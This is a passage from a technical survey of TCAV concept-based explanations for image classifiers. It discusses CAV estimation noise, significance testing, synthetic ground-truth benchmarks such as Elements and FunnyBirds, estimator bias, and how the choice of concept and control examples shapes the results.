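An auditor with 2,000 random inputs can use them all to compute one CAV, or divide them into 20 batches of 100, compute a CAV and a TCAV score from each batch, and average the 20 scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over batches when the aim is a stable score. In their test with 2,000 random images, the variance of the average fell as they divided the images into more batches. Doubling the number of batches multiplied the computing time by about 1.5. They recommend a single CAV with N as large as possible when the aim is a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from the network by editing its activations.

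Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue that dividing the sample is a mistake for scores too. Their objection starts from a simple model of one input. Its sensitivity S follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where μ is the sensitivity to the long-run average CAV and N is the number of examples behind the CAV. With Φ(*t*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, the chance that the input counts as positive is

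Φ(√N μ/σ)

Dividing the sample into *s* batches replaces N with N/*s*, so each CAV is noisier and the chance moves towards 0.5. Averaging the batches makes the result more repeatable but can't undo this shift, because it occurs in every batch.

Their alternative is to compute one CAV from all the data and replace the sign count with a smooth curve. For a class with *m* inputs, the score is

(1/*m*) Σ Φ(κ Sᵢ/τᵢ)

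where Sᵢ is the sensitivity of input *i*, τᵢ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity due to the random choice of examples, and κ sets how steep the curve is. (The α in the method's name is the steepness before this scaling, κ/τᵢ.) An input with zero sensitivity contributes 0.5, and an input contributes nearly 0 or 1 only if its sensitivity is large compared with its noise. As κ grows, the score turns back into the ordinary TCAV score.

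Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, each input contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive given the observed one, assuming no prior view of its size or sign. By this standard, they call ordinary TCAV overconfident, because each input contributes 0 or 1 even when its true sensitivity is almost as likely to be negative as positive, and they call the average over batches underconfident. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the smooth score has the same mean as the average over *s* batches, and its variance is never larger.

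Intuitively, the second result holds because the smooth score removes the noise that dividing the sample into batches adds. The full sample fixes the overall CAV, but the batch CAVs still scatter around it, depending on which examples land in which batch. The smooth score equals the average result over that scatter. For a neutral input (μ = 0), the variance falls by a third with two batches and by about 36% with many. An earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly different curve and an approximate variance formula, gave a reduction of about half.

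The next table applies these formulas to the 2,000 inputs. It shows the mean and standard deviation of one input's contribution, first for an input with a clear positive effect (μ/σ = 0.1) and then for a neutral one.

| Method | Clear input: mean | Clear input: deviation | Neutral input: mean | Neutral input: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, sign count | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 batches of 100, averaged | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
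| 200 batches of 10, averaged | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| One CAV, smooth, κ = 1 | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| One CAV, smooth, matched to 20 batches | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Each side is right about one kind of input. Averaging over batches makes the score much more stable for the neutral input, but for the clear input, dividing the sample makes the score less accurate and less stable than using a single CAV. The smooth score with κ = 1 doesn't solve the borderline problem either. A neutral input's contribution is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 0.29 instead of 0.50, but adding more controls doesn't reduce it.

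The table also shows that two analysts who audit the same network with the same total sample could report 0.84 and 0.62 for the clear input only because they chose different batch sizes. An averaged TCAV score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of controls per run.

Schnoor and colleagues checked their formulas in simulations with ten batches and positive, negative and neutral effects. The simulated means and variances closely matched the predicted ones. The simulated sensitivities came from the same normal model as the formulas, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether real activations fit that model. The guarantee for a whole class of inputs assumes normally distributed activations, a difference-of-means CAV, and equal-sized batches that divide both the concept set and the controls. It also assumes that the analyst knows the true covariance of the CAV. In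 practice the analyst has to estimate it, so the match with the averaged score is no longer exact.

For many audits the dispute matters less than it seems, because random controls are easy to get, and an auditor who gets more of them can add runs without making each run smaller. Extra runs also need little computation. The network's gradients for the zebra photographs don't depend on the CAV, so the auditor computes them once, and each extra run needs only the new controls' activations, a new CAV and some dot products.

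### Noise from the concept pictures

The 1/N law describes what happens when an analyst reruns the method with the same concept pictures. Another analyst with a different 50 pictures of stripes would get a different limit. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept set as a random sample too. For the difference of means with *n* concept examples and N controls, the variance of the CAV becomes

Var(CAV) = (variance of one concept example)/*n* + (variance of one control)/N

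As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same. Suppose concept examples and controls have the same variance, V, and there are 50 concept examples. The total is then 0.040V with 50 controls, 0.022V with 500, and 0.0202V with 5,000. Adding more controls can't bring it below 0.02V, because the first term alone is 0.02V.

The effect on a single input is easy to calculate. For the difference of means, the analyst takes the dot product of each example's activations with the zebra photograph's gradient. The sensitivity is the average of these numbers over the concept set minus their average over the controls, and τ is the standard error of that difference. Suppose the numbers have standard deviation 2 among 50 concept pictures and 3 among 500 controls, and the averages differ by 0.5. Then

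τ = √(2²/50 + 3²/500) ≈ 0.31

and the probability that the true sensitivity is positive is Φ(0.5/0.31), or about 0.94. If the analyst treats the 50 pictures as fixed, the first term under the root disappears, τ falls to about 0.13, and the probability rises to 0.9999. The higher figure answers whether these 50 pictures raise the zebra score. An auditor who wants to know about stripes in general should use the lower one, and even that assumes the pictures are a random sample of striped things.

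Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples. Larger concept sets generally gave steadier CAVs and sensitivities, but the TCAV score was again less predictable. They add that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

### What a significant t-test leaves open

Whether the t-test finds a difference between concept and random CAVs depends on the size of the gap and on the number of runs, which the analyst chooses. Suppose the concept CAVs average 0.52, the random CAVs average 0.50, and both groups have a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.1. With *n* runs in each group,

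t = 0.02 / (0.1 × √(2/*n*))

| Runs per group | t | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | below 0.0001 |

The network and the gap are the same in every row. At the 0.01 threshold that Nicolson and colleagues use, the gap is not significant with their 30 runs (t = 0.77) but is significant with the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically used (t = 3.2). Few auditors would act on a gap of 0.02, which means that the concept direction favours the class for two more inputs in a hundred than a random direction does.

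A significant result therefore shows that the analyst did enough runs to detect the gap. The auditor can judge separately whether the gap is large enough to matter by setting a minimum in advance and reporting the gap with its margin of error. With 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for the gap is 0.02 ± 0.009, which rules out a gap as large as 0.05.

The comparison also omits the noise from the choice of concept pictures, because all the concept CAVs share one concept set, while each random CAV comes from its own pair of random sets. Suppose an analyst picks 50 random photographs, calls them a concept and uses them in every run. Their average activations won't exactly match those of random photographs in general, so their mean TCAV score will almost certainly differ slightly from the null score. With enough runs, this meaningless concept will test as significant, because additional runs reduce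 the run-to-run noise but not the difference caused by the choice of photographs.

Mock concept sets, like those in the test of the whole grid, give a fairer baseline. The auditor runs the full procedure on, say, 99 sets of 50 random photographs each, and checks whether the real concept's mean is further from the null score than the mean of every mock set. Adding runs per set makes each mean more precise but doesn't remove the spread between mock sets, so repetition alone can no longer make a trivial gap significant.

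The scores from the random CAVs also aren't independent, because Nicolson and colleagues build these CAVs from pairs of random sets. Ten sets give 45 pairs, and each set appears in nine of them. The formula for t assumes independence, so it can overstate how precisely the analyst knows the null score.

### Many concepts and many layers

Audits usually test more than one concept. Testing 20 concepts at five layers takes 100 tests. If none of the concepts had any effect, a threshold of 0.01 would still produce one false positive on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

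For 100 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 1% even when the tests are correlated, as they usually are here because the same pictures go through every layer. The correction is strict, so it can miss real but modest effects. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* results. With 100 tests and *q* = 0.05, at least ten concept-layer pairs pass if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.005. On average, no more than a share *q* of the accepted results are false, provided the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense.

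Neither correction solves the problem of repetition, because the gap of 0.02 would pass even the threshold of 0.0001 with fewer than 800 runs per group. Mock concept sets can handle both problems. The auditor replaces all 20 concept sets with random pictures, runs the 100 analyses, records the largest gap from the null score, and does this 99 times. A real concept passes at the 0.01 level if its gap exceeds all 99 of these largest gaps. This takes 9,900 extra analyses, each with several runs, which is a good reason to use the difference of means. Whichever correction the auditor chooses, the number of tests has to include the concepts and layers that the analyst tried and then dropped.

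## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Extra runs and stricter thresholds can make a TCAV score repeatable. To check whether the score is also correct, researchers need a network whose use of the concept they know by other means. They get one by planting the concept in the training images or generating the images from scratch.

### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues ran such a test in the paper that introduced TCAV. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. A noise parameter *p* set how reliable the captions were. At *p* = 0, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At *p* = 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word instead, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each with a different value of *p*.

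The captions' reliability alone does not show what a network learned. At *p* = 0, for example, the picture and the caption both identify the class perfectly, and the network may use either or both. Kim and colleagues therefore tested each network on images without captions. High accuracy meant the network could do without the caption, and a drop meant it had relied on it. They then computed one CAV for each class from its photographs and another from its captions, with the surrounding pixels shuffled.

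For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the captions were perfectly reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score both rose as the captions became noisier. All the CAVs in these results had passed the t-test over repeated runs, so the scores were stable, and they also matched the known answer.

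Kim and colleagues reasonably call their benchmark an "approximated ground truth". Accuracy without captions shows whether the network can classify the picture alone, but not how much it relies on a caption when there is one. A network that used the caption when there was one, and the picture only when there wasn't, would also do well on images without captions. Testing with the wrong caption on each photograph would have revealed this. The comparison also covers only the direction in which scores move, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether 0.8 is closer to the truth than 0.6.

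Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two in 52% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The comparison with TCAV was uneven because the workers judged only the saliency maps, while the researchers read the TCAV scores themselves.

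### Elements, a dataset built from known concepts

Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which they control every concept. Each image is 256 pixels square and contains four objects. The objects vary in colour, shape and texture, and also in brightness, size, position and the exact placement of the texture. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Each combination of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted red squares", is a class, for a total of 69. An image usually belongs to several classes.

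This design forces a network to combine concepts. An image with a striped square and a plain triangle contains stripes and a triangle but no striped triangle, so detecting stripes and triangles separately is not enough. A small network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98% accuracy on new images in the standard version, which has more colours and shapes. Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network could reach this accuracy only by using the concepts as the class definitions require. If so, they have a known answer to compare with the TCAV scores.

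They then trained networks on three versions of the simple dataset that differ only in how closely red and triangle go together:

| Version | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| First | Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| Second | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Slightly positive |
| Third | Red objects are always triangles, and triangles are always red | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

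Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two CAVs, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. CAVs for colours that exclude each other tended to have negative similarity even in the first version. A "red" CAV therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green", although it is labelled only "red".

The test case is the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't involve colour. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores at several layers. In the second, "red" scored high at several layers too. Each score came from repeated CAVs with different random controls, so neither redrawing the controls nor changing the layer removed the effect. (For some other concepts and classes in Elements, layers contradicted one another.)

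### Does the network ignore red?

Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for "red" misleading. They think the network is unlikely to use red because it misclassified none of the 2,374 test images, out of 5,000, that contain striped triangles. This result puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/2,374, or 0.13%, on how often the network misses a striped triangle, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the network uses red.

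Suppose the network's score for "striped triangles" is

8 × (a striped triangle is present) + 1 × (something red is present) − 4

and the network answers yes when the score is above zero. Images with a striped triangle score 4 or 5, and images without one score −4 or −3. The network never makes a mistake, yet red raises the score by 1 in every image. A TCAV score of 1 for red would be correct in this case, though the effect is only an eighth of the size of the main one.

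The network could even use red heavily. In the second version every red object is a triangle, so any red striped object is a striped triangle. A network could identify the red ones by colour and texture and the blue and green ones by shape, and still classify every image correctly. Training on this version encourages that shortcut. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that the network can recognise striped triangles without using red, since some are blue or green, but not that it ignores red when red is present.

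A better test would draw the same image twice, once with a blue striped triangle and once with a red one, and compare the class scores. Both images can occur in the second version, so neither would be unfamiliar to the network. Elements generates an image in about 0.004 seconds, so 1,000 pairs would take about 8 seconds. If changing the colour barely changed the class score, but replacing stripes with spots changed it a lot, the high TCAV score for "red" would be an error of the CAV. The third version has no blue triangles or red squares, so this test would require unfamiliar images there.

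The concept pictures could also cause the effect. Nicolson and colleagues generate pictures of "red" by filling an image with four red objects whose shapes and textures occur in the dataset. Every picture of "red" in the second version therefore shows red triangles, and a CAV that separates them from random images will partly represent triangles. We would then expect a high score for "red" even from a network that uses only shape and texture. I think this explanation is more likely, because the two CAVs also grew more similar, but the published results don't rule out the other one.

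### Stripes on the left

Another version of Elements has classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, stripes should matter on the left side of the image but not on the right. Nicolson and colleagues made concept sets in which striped objects appeared only on one side, and similar sets for triangles. "Striped left" and "triangle left" scored high, while "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from the null score. TCAV therefore recovered the planted rule, although a non-significant score does not prove that there is no effect.

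Ordinary "striped" and "triangle" CAVs, built from pictures in which the objects could appear anywhere, also scored high for this class. These scores are correct, but an auditor who saw only those scores would not learn that position matters.

To make the position visible, Nicolson and colleagues put the CAV back into the layer's grid and compute the length of its list of numbers in each cell:

spatial norm of cell (*i*, *j*) = √(sum of the squared CAV entries in that cell)

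Cells with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to the concept sensitivity. For "red left", the large norms were on the left. When the concept could appear anywhere, the average over 30 CAVs was even across the grid. On ImageNet, however, the individual "striped" CAVs were patchy, with a different pattern for each set of controls. Averaging over repeated runs evens out this accidental patchiness, but not a bias in the concept set that all the runs share. For example, if the striped animals in an auditor's concept set always stand in the middle of the photograph, every run will measure the effect of stripes in the middle.

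### When the classifier points the wrong way

A linear classifier can return the wrong direction even when the concept set differs from the controls only in the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain that the classifier is trained to separate the two sets, and the best way to do so may be to cancel out noise unrelated to the concept. Brain imaging researchers had already described the same problem in linear models of brain activity.

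Consider a layer with two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 on average and leave the second unchanged, so the concept direction is (1, 0). Both activations also vary from picture to picture for other reasons, such as lighting, and they tend to rise and fall together. In both sets, each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8:

Σ = [ 1, 0.8 ; 0.8, 1 ]

The classifier scores each picture by adding the first activation to *w* times the second. Whatever *w* is, the striped pictures score 1 higher on average, because stripes do not change the second activation. But the variance of the scores within each set is

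1 + 1.6*w* + *w*²

which is smallest at *w* = −0.8, where it equals 0.36. The best separating direction is therefore (1, −0.8). In effect, it uses the second activation to estimate the lighting and subtracts it. More generally, when two normally distributed sets have the same covariance Σ, the best direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between their means.

The tilted direction (1, −0.8) is arctan(0.8), or about 39 degrees, away from the true concept direction (1, 0). It classifies better, with about 80% accuracy against 69%, so an analyst who used CAV accuracy to choose between them would choose the wrong one.

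The tilt can reverse a TCAV score. If an input's gradient is (0.3, 1), the sensitivity along the true direction, (1, 0), is 0.3, so moving the activations that way raises the class score. Along the tilted CAV, which is (1, −0.8) before scaling to length 1, the sensitivity is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. If all the inputs in the class had similar gradients, the TCAV score would be 0 instead of 1. With a gradient of (0, −1), stripes have no effect on the class score, but the tilted CAV gives a sensitivity of 0.8.

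More data does not correct the error, because an unpenalised logistic regression converges to (1, −0.8) as the number of examples grows. The limit in Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N law is therefore the wrong direction here. An analyst with 500 large control sets would get nearly the same wrong answer 500 times, with a very small p-value.

The difference of means converges to (1, 0) because noise that affects both sets equally cancels when the means are subtracted. Pahde and colleagues recommend it for this reason and call the result a pattern-CAV. A strong penalty on large weights also reduces the tilt. In ridge regression, a penalty that adds λ to each variance gives the direction (1 + λ, −0.8), which is 22 degrees from (1, 0) when λ = 1 and 5 degrees when λ = 9. This may partly explain why Wenkmann and Garreau found the estimators' directions so similar, while others find that the choice of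 estimator matters.

The scale of the activations can cause a second error. Suppose stripes raise two activations by 1 each, and the noise in each is equally large and unrelated to the noise in the other. A classifier then finds the correct direction, (1, 1). If every value of the first activation is multiplied by ten, the concept direction becomes (10, 1), but logistic regression shrinks the corresponding weight tenfold and returns (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees from the correct direction. Rescaling the activations before fitting prevents this, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip this step.

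The difference of means also picks up any other average difference between the two sets. If the striped pictures in the first example are also brighter, so that the means differ by (1, 0.5), the difference of means is 27 degrees from the true direction. The classifier gives (0.6, −0.3), which is 27 degrees off on the other side. Both estimates are wrong, but the auditor can tell from their disagreement that there is a problem.

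### Testing the estimators on planted concepts

To measure this error in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues needed images whose true concept direction they could compute. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin photograph dataset, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a dataset for estimating children's bone age. They also used FunnyBirds, a generator of cartoon birds, to make ten classes. They gave each class one distinguishing part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and randomized all other parts.

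For any such image, they can produce a twin without the concept. The difference between the twins' activations is the true direction for that image. In VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine was, at every layer and in all three datasets. The support vector machine better separated images with the concept from images without it, as expected from the two-activation example. Rescaling the activations brought the classifiers closer to the true direction, but not as close as the difference of means.

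Pahde and colleagues next computed TCAV scores for the FunnyBirds classes. A network that recognises these birds has to use the distinguishing part, so the score should be far from 0.5. They report the average of |TCAV score − 0.5|, which is at most 0.5. With the difference of means, this average reached 0.5 for all three networks tested. With each of four kinds of linear classifier, it also reached 0.5 for ResNet18 but was lower for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. In one VGG16 example, the sensitivity was positive on the bird's wing, but noise from the rest of the image made the total negative.

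The measure is lenient because it depends on how consistent a CAV's effect is and ignores the sign, so a TCAV score of 0 gets the same full mark as a score of 1. ResNet18's perfect marks are also less impressive than they look, because its sensitivity was spread over the whole image instead of concentrated on the part.

A more demanding test is to use the CAV to repair the network. When Pahde and colleagues put the timestamp on every test image, VGG16's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.28, so the network had learned to rely on it. They then trained the network further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the CAV. If the CAV points along the timestamp's true direction, this penalty should make the network ignore the timestamp. The table shows accuracy when every test image carries the planted feature.

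| Network | Planted feature | Before repair | Support vector machine | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

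The difference of means did better in five of the six cases, and the standard errors given for VGG16 and ResNet18 are about 0.01. However, it sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. For ResNet18 and the timestamp, that accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the support vector machine. The 2025 conference version by Pahde and colleagues adds two types of network, including a Vision Transformer, and again reports benefits for the difference of means.

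The choice of estimator therefore matters more than it first appeared. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier is still better for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. But TCAV requires the direction in which the concept moves the activations, and an auditor has good reason to start with the difference of means to estimate it.

### Errors that agreement exposes and errors that it repeats

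The errors in these experiments call for different checks.

| Source of error | Changes that leave it in place | Changes that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance features of one set of controls | More images of the class being explained | New random controls |
| A classifier cancels correlated noise | New random controls, more data, often another layer | Difference of means, a much stronger penalty |
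| The concept always appears with another one | New random controls, more pictures from the same source | Examples or controls that separate the two |
| The concept always appears in the same place | New random controls, another estimator | Moving or flipping the concept in the pictures |

Redrawing random controls is the most common check, but it reliably exposes only the error in the first row. Suppose the 36-cell grid were applied to "red" in the second version of Elements. Three people who each collected red objects from that world would all collect triangles. Whether the controls were random images or plain textures, the red examples would differ from them in shape as well as colour, so all 36 cells could agree.

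Blue and green triangles would be better controls, because they differ from the red ones only in colour. If the score for "red" stayed high against those controls, the case that the network uses red would be much stronger. If it dropped to the null score, the earlier agreement probably came from the triangles. The third version has no such controls, so an auditor could vary every other setting without learning which of the two concepts matters.

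### From synthetic images to photographs

One clear case is enough to show that a stable score can be wrong, and these experiments provide one. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because Nicolson and colleagues chose how closely to link red and triangle, and Pahde and colleagues chose what to plant and how often.

Some of the patterns weaken as the data become more varied. The negative similarity between colours was smaller with six colours than with three, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that natural photographs, whose concepts rarely divide so neatly, would show such groupings. The associations on ImageNet were less clear-cut but still made sense. For example, the CAV for "field" was most similar to those for "grass" and "earth", and the CAV for "sidewalk" resembled the one for "hedge", probably because many of the hedge pictures also show a path or road.

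Concepts are also entangled in real photographs. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report that "beard" and "necktie" get similar directions in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because both often appear in pictures of men. The link is looser than in the third version of Elements, so an auditor can still look for pictures of beards without neckties. But a concept in photographs may also be tied to something no one has thought to name, whereas in Elements the suspect pair was known in advance.

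The evidence on estimators is weaker outside the planted cases. Pahde and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of real sticking plasters in the skin photographs. For ResNet18, accuracy on images with a plaster pasted in was 0.79 both before and after the repair, with every estimator. For EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 0.82 to 0.79 with the difference of means. The plasters had little effect on these two networks before the repair, so the test provides little basis for comparing the estimators.

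Success on synthetic data deserves less weight than failure. Captions, timestamps and coloured wings are easy to define and easy to find in the activations, unlike the clinical concepts in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma study. Failure on such easy cases is reason to doubt the method everywhere, while a method that succeeds on them may still fail on harder concepts. An auditor can test the procedure on more realistic images by planting a known feature in the data at hand, training a copy of the network on that data, and checking whether the same concept-set size, controls, layer and estimator recover the feature. However, the copy may not represent the auditor's real concept in the same way as the original network does.

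## Experiments that change the concept examples or the control examples

Nobody knows in advance which concepts an ordinary trained network uses, so experiments on such networks can't show whether an explanation is right or wrong. Researchers can instead keep the network fixed, vary the examples, and measure how much the explanation changes.

### One network explained with two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same ResNet18 network twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 images from the Pascal dataset. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or corn field. Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for the objects in each image.

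They tried three types of explanation. The simplest is a formula that predicts the network's output from the labels of the objects in the picture. For hockey arenas, the formula based on ADE20k labels put most weight on concepts such as "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", while the one based on Pascal labels put most weight on "plaything" and "road". Another method, NetDissect, names individual neurons after the labelled objects that activate them most. About half of the 123 neurons they compared (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix) got very different names with the two datasets. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

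For the third type, they fitted a CAV to each dataset for each of 32 common concepts, using the last layer before the class scores. They checked that the CAVs could recognise their concepts by measuring the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows five concepts they picked at random.

| Concept | AUC on ADE20k | AUC on Pascal | Cosine between the two CAVs |
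|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Box | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Pole | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Bag | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

Across all 32 concepts, the average cosine between two CAVs with the same name was about 0.08, or an angle of about 85 degrees. They were almost perpendicular, even though each was good at recognising its concept in its own dataset. High CAV accuracy therefore does not guarantee that another analyst's examples would give a similar direction.

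Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets cause this. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. A "bed" CAV trained on Pascal images may therefore partly represent sleeping dogs.

They also measured how well each dataset represents the photographs the network was trained on. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. In the same test for a bird classifier, using images like its training data, the match was 89.3%. They treat each figure as an upper limit on how much of the model an explanation built from that dataset could capture, and they advise choosing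 examples that resemble the training data.

The experiment compares vectors, not TCAV scores, so it doesn't show how often a TCAV verdict would change. Even perpendicular CAVs can give the same score. If every input has the gradient (1, 1), the CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a TCAV score of 1. Switching datasets also changed both the concept examples and the controls at once, because each CAV separated images with the label from images in the same dataset without it.

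### How similar repeated CAVs are

To judge whether a cosine of 0.08 is low, one needs to know how similar two CAVs are when their examples come from the same source. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measured something close to this. They fitted each CAV N = 15 times and defined its stability as

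stability = separability × consistency

separability = (1/N) Σᵢ F1(CAVᵢ)

consistency = 2/(N(N − 1)) Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(CAVᵢ, CAVⱼ)

F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases the classifier detects, and is at most 1. Consistency is the average cosine over all pairs of runs.

They tested three image classifiers on stripes, zigzags and dots, and three object detectors, which locate objects in a picture, on heads, legs and torsos. For each network they compared CAVs of different sizes. A full CAV has one entry for every channel at every position in the layer's grid. Averaging each channel over the grid leaves one entry per channel, so a CAV for the 14-by-14 layer with 512 channels described earlier would shrink from 100,352 entries to 512.

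The smaller CAVs were the most stable overall. Each of the six networks reached a stability between 0.88 and 0.92 at its best layer. Full CAVs often separated the concepts just as well but varied more between runs. In ResNet50, for example, their consistency was between 0.62 and 0.75. Averaging removes all information about position from the smaller CAVs, so they could not have exposed the left-sided stripes in Elements.

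Stability is the product of consistency and separability, so very different results can have similar stability scores. In one layer of the detector Faster R-CNN, full CAVs had a consistency of 0.64 and a separability of 0.87, for a stability of 0.56. In one layer of the detector SSD, CAVs averaged over channels had a consistency of 0.92 and a separability of 0.61, for a stability of 0.57. An auditor should report both factors, because the Faster R-CNN CAVs recognise the concept well but point in varying directions, while the SSD CAVs are repeatable but recognise it poorly.

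These results help with the figure of 0.08. Think of a CAV as *m* + *e*, where *m* is the vector that unlimited examples from the same source would give and *e* is random error. In a space with many dimensions, the errors from two independent samples are nearly perpendicular. If *r* is the typical cosine between two CAVs from separate samples of one source, then for sources A and B

observed cosine ≈ cos(*m*_A, *m*_B) × √(*r*_A × *r*_B)

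In the last ResNet50 layer that Mikriukov and colleagues measured, the averaged CAVs had a consistency of 0.87. If the scene network's CAVs were equally repeatable (*r* = 0.87), the cosine without noise would be 0.08/0.87, or about 0.09, and the datasets would give different directions. If *r* were only 0.1, the cosine without noise would be 0.8, and almost all of the difference would be noise. The first case seems more likely, but the two studies used different networks and concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report *r*. They could have measured it by splitting each dataset in half and comparing the CAVs fitted to each half.

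The choice of estimator could also contribute to the angle between the CAVs. They were fitted with logistic regression, which can tilt a CAV to cancel correlated noise, and that noise may differ between datasets. Repeating the comparison with the difference of means would show how much of the angle comes from the estimator.

### How many concept examples are enough

Mikriukov and colleagues also varied the number of training examples per concept. More examples made the CAVs more stable, but 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 in their results and at least 60 in their conclusion. The 30 pictures per concept that Kim and colleagues collected from a web search are fewer than either recommendation.

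The similar trend that Wenkmann and Garreau found needs careful reading, because their runs draw from a single pool of examples. If each run draws M of the P pictures in a pool without replacement, the variance of their average contains an extra factor of

(P − M)/(P − 1)

With 40 pictures from a pool of 50, this factor is 10/49, or about 0.2. The runs look about a fifth as variable as they would with fresh pictures, because they mostly reuse the same ones. An auditor with 50 pictures of stripes can't learn by resampling them how much the result would change with another person's 50.

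### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined which concepts belong in an explanation. An explanation that cites beds as the reason for the class "bedroom" seems to depend on the network recognising beds at least as easily as bedrooms. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's features and compared their performance with the scene network's on its classes. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when images with the concept come near the top of a ranking, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

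The median was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was larger in a dataset of birds, where the median was 2.3% for concepts such as plumage features and 65.9% for species. They then used another explanation method to find the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

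Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Their comparison somewhat favours the classes, though, because training adjusted all the scene network's layers to recognise scenes, while the concept classifiers were linear, used fixed features and sometimes had little more than ten positive examples.

The rule itself is also too strict, because a network can combine several weak cues into a strong one. Suppose five independent cues each indicate the right answer 70% of the time. A majority vote is then right with probability

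10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The vote combines all of the cues and is more accurate than any one of them. Poor recognition is a good reason to distrust a CAV, since the direction may reflect something else, but it is weaker evidence that the network ignores the concept.

### What the controls make the CAV mean

A CAV depends on the control examples as well as the concept examples, so switching to a different kind of control can reverse the sign of the sensitivity.

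Suppose a layer has three activations: one responds to stripes, one to close-ups of a surface and one to dots. The concept set consists of close-ups of striped fabric, with average activations (1, 1, 0). The score of the class being explained has the gradient (0.4, −0.6, 0.5) at every input, so stripes and dots raise the score and close-ups lower it. In the table, the CAV is the concept set's average activations minus the control set's, without scaling to length 1.

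| Controls | Average activations | CAV | Sensitivity | What the sensitivity compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
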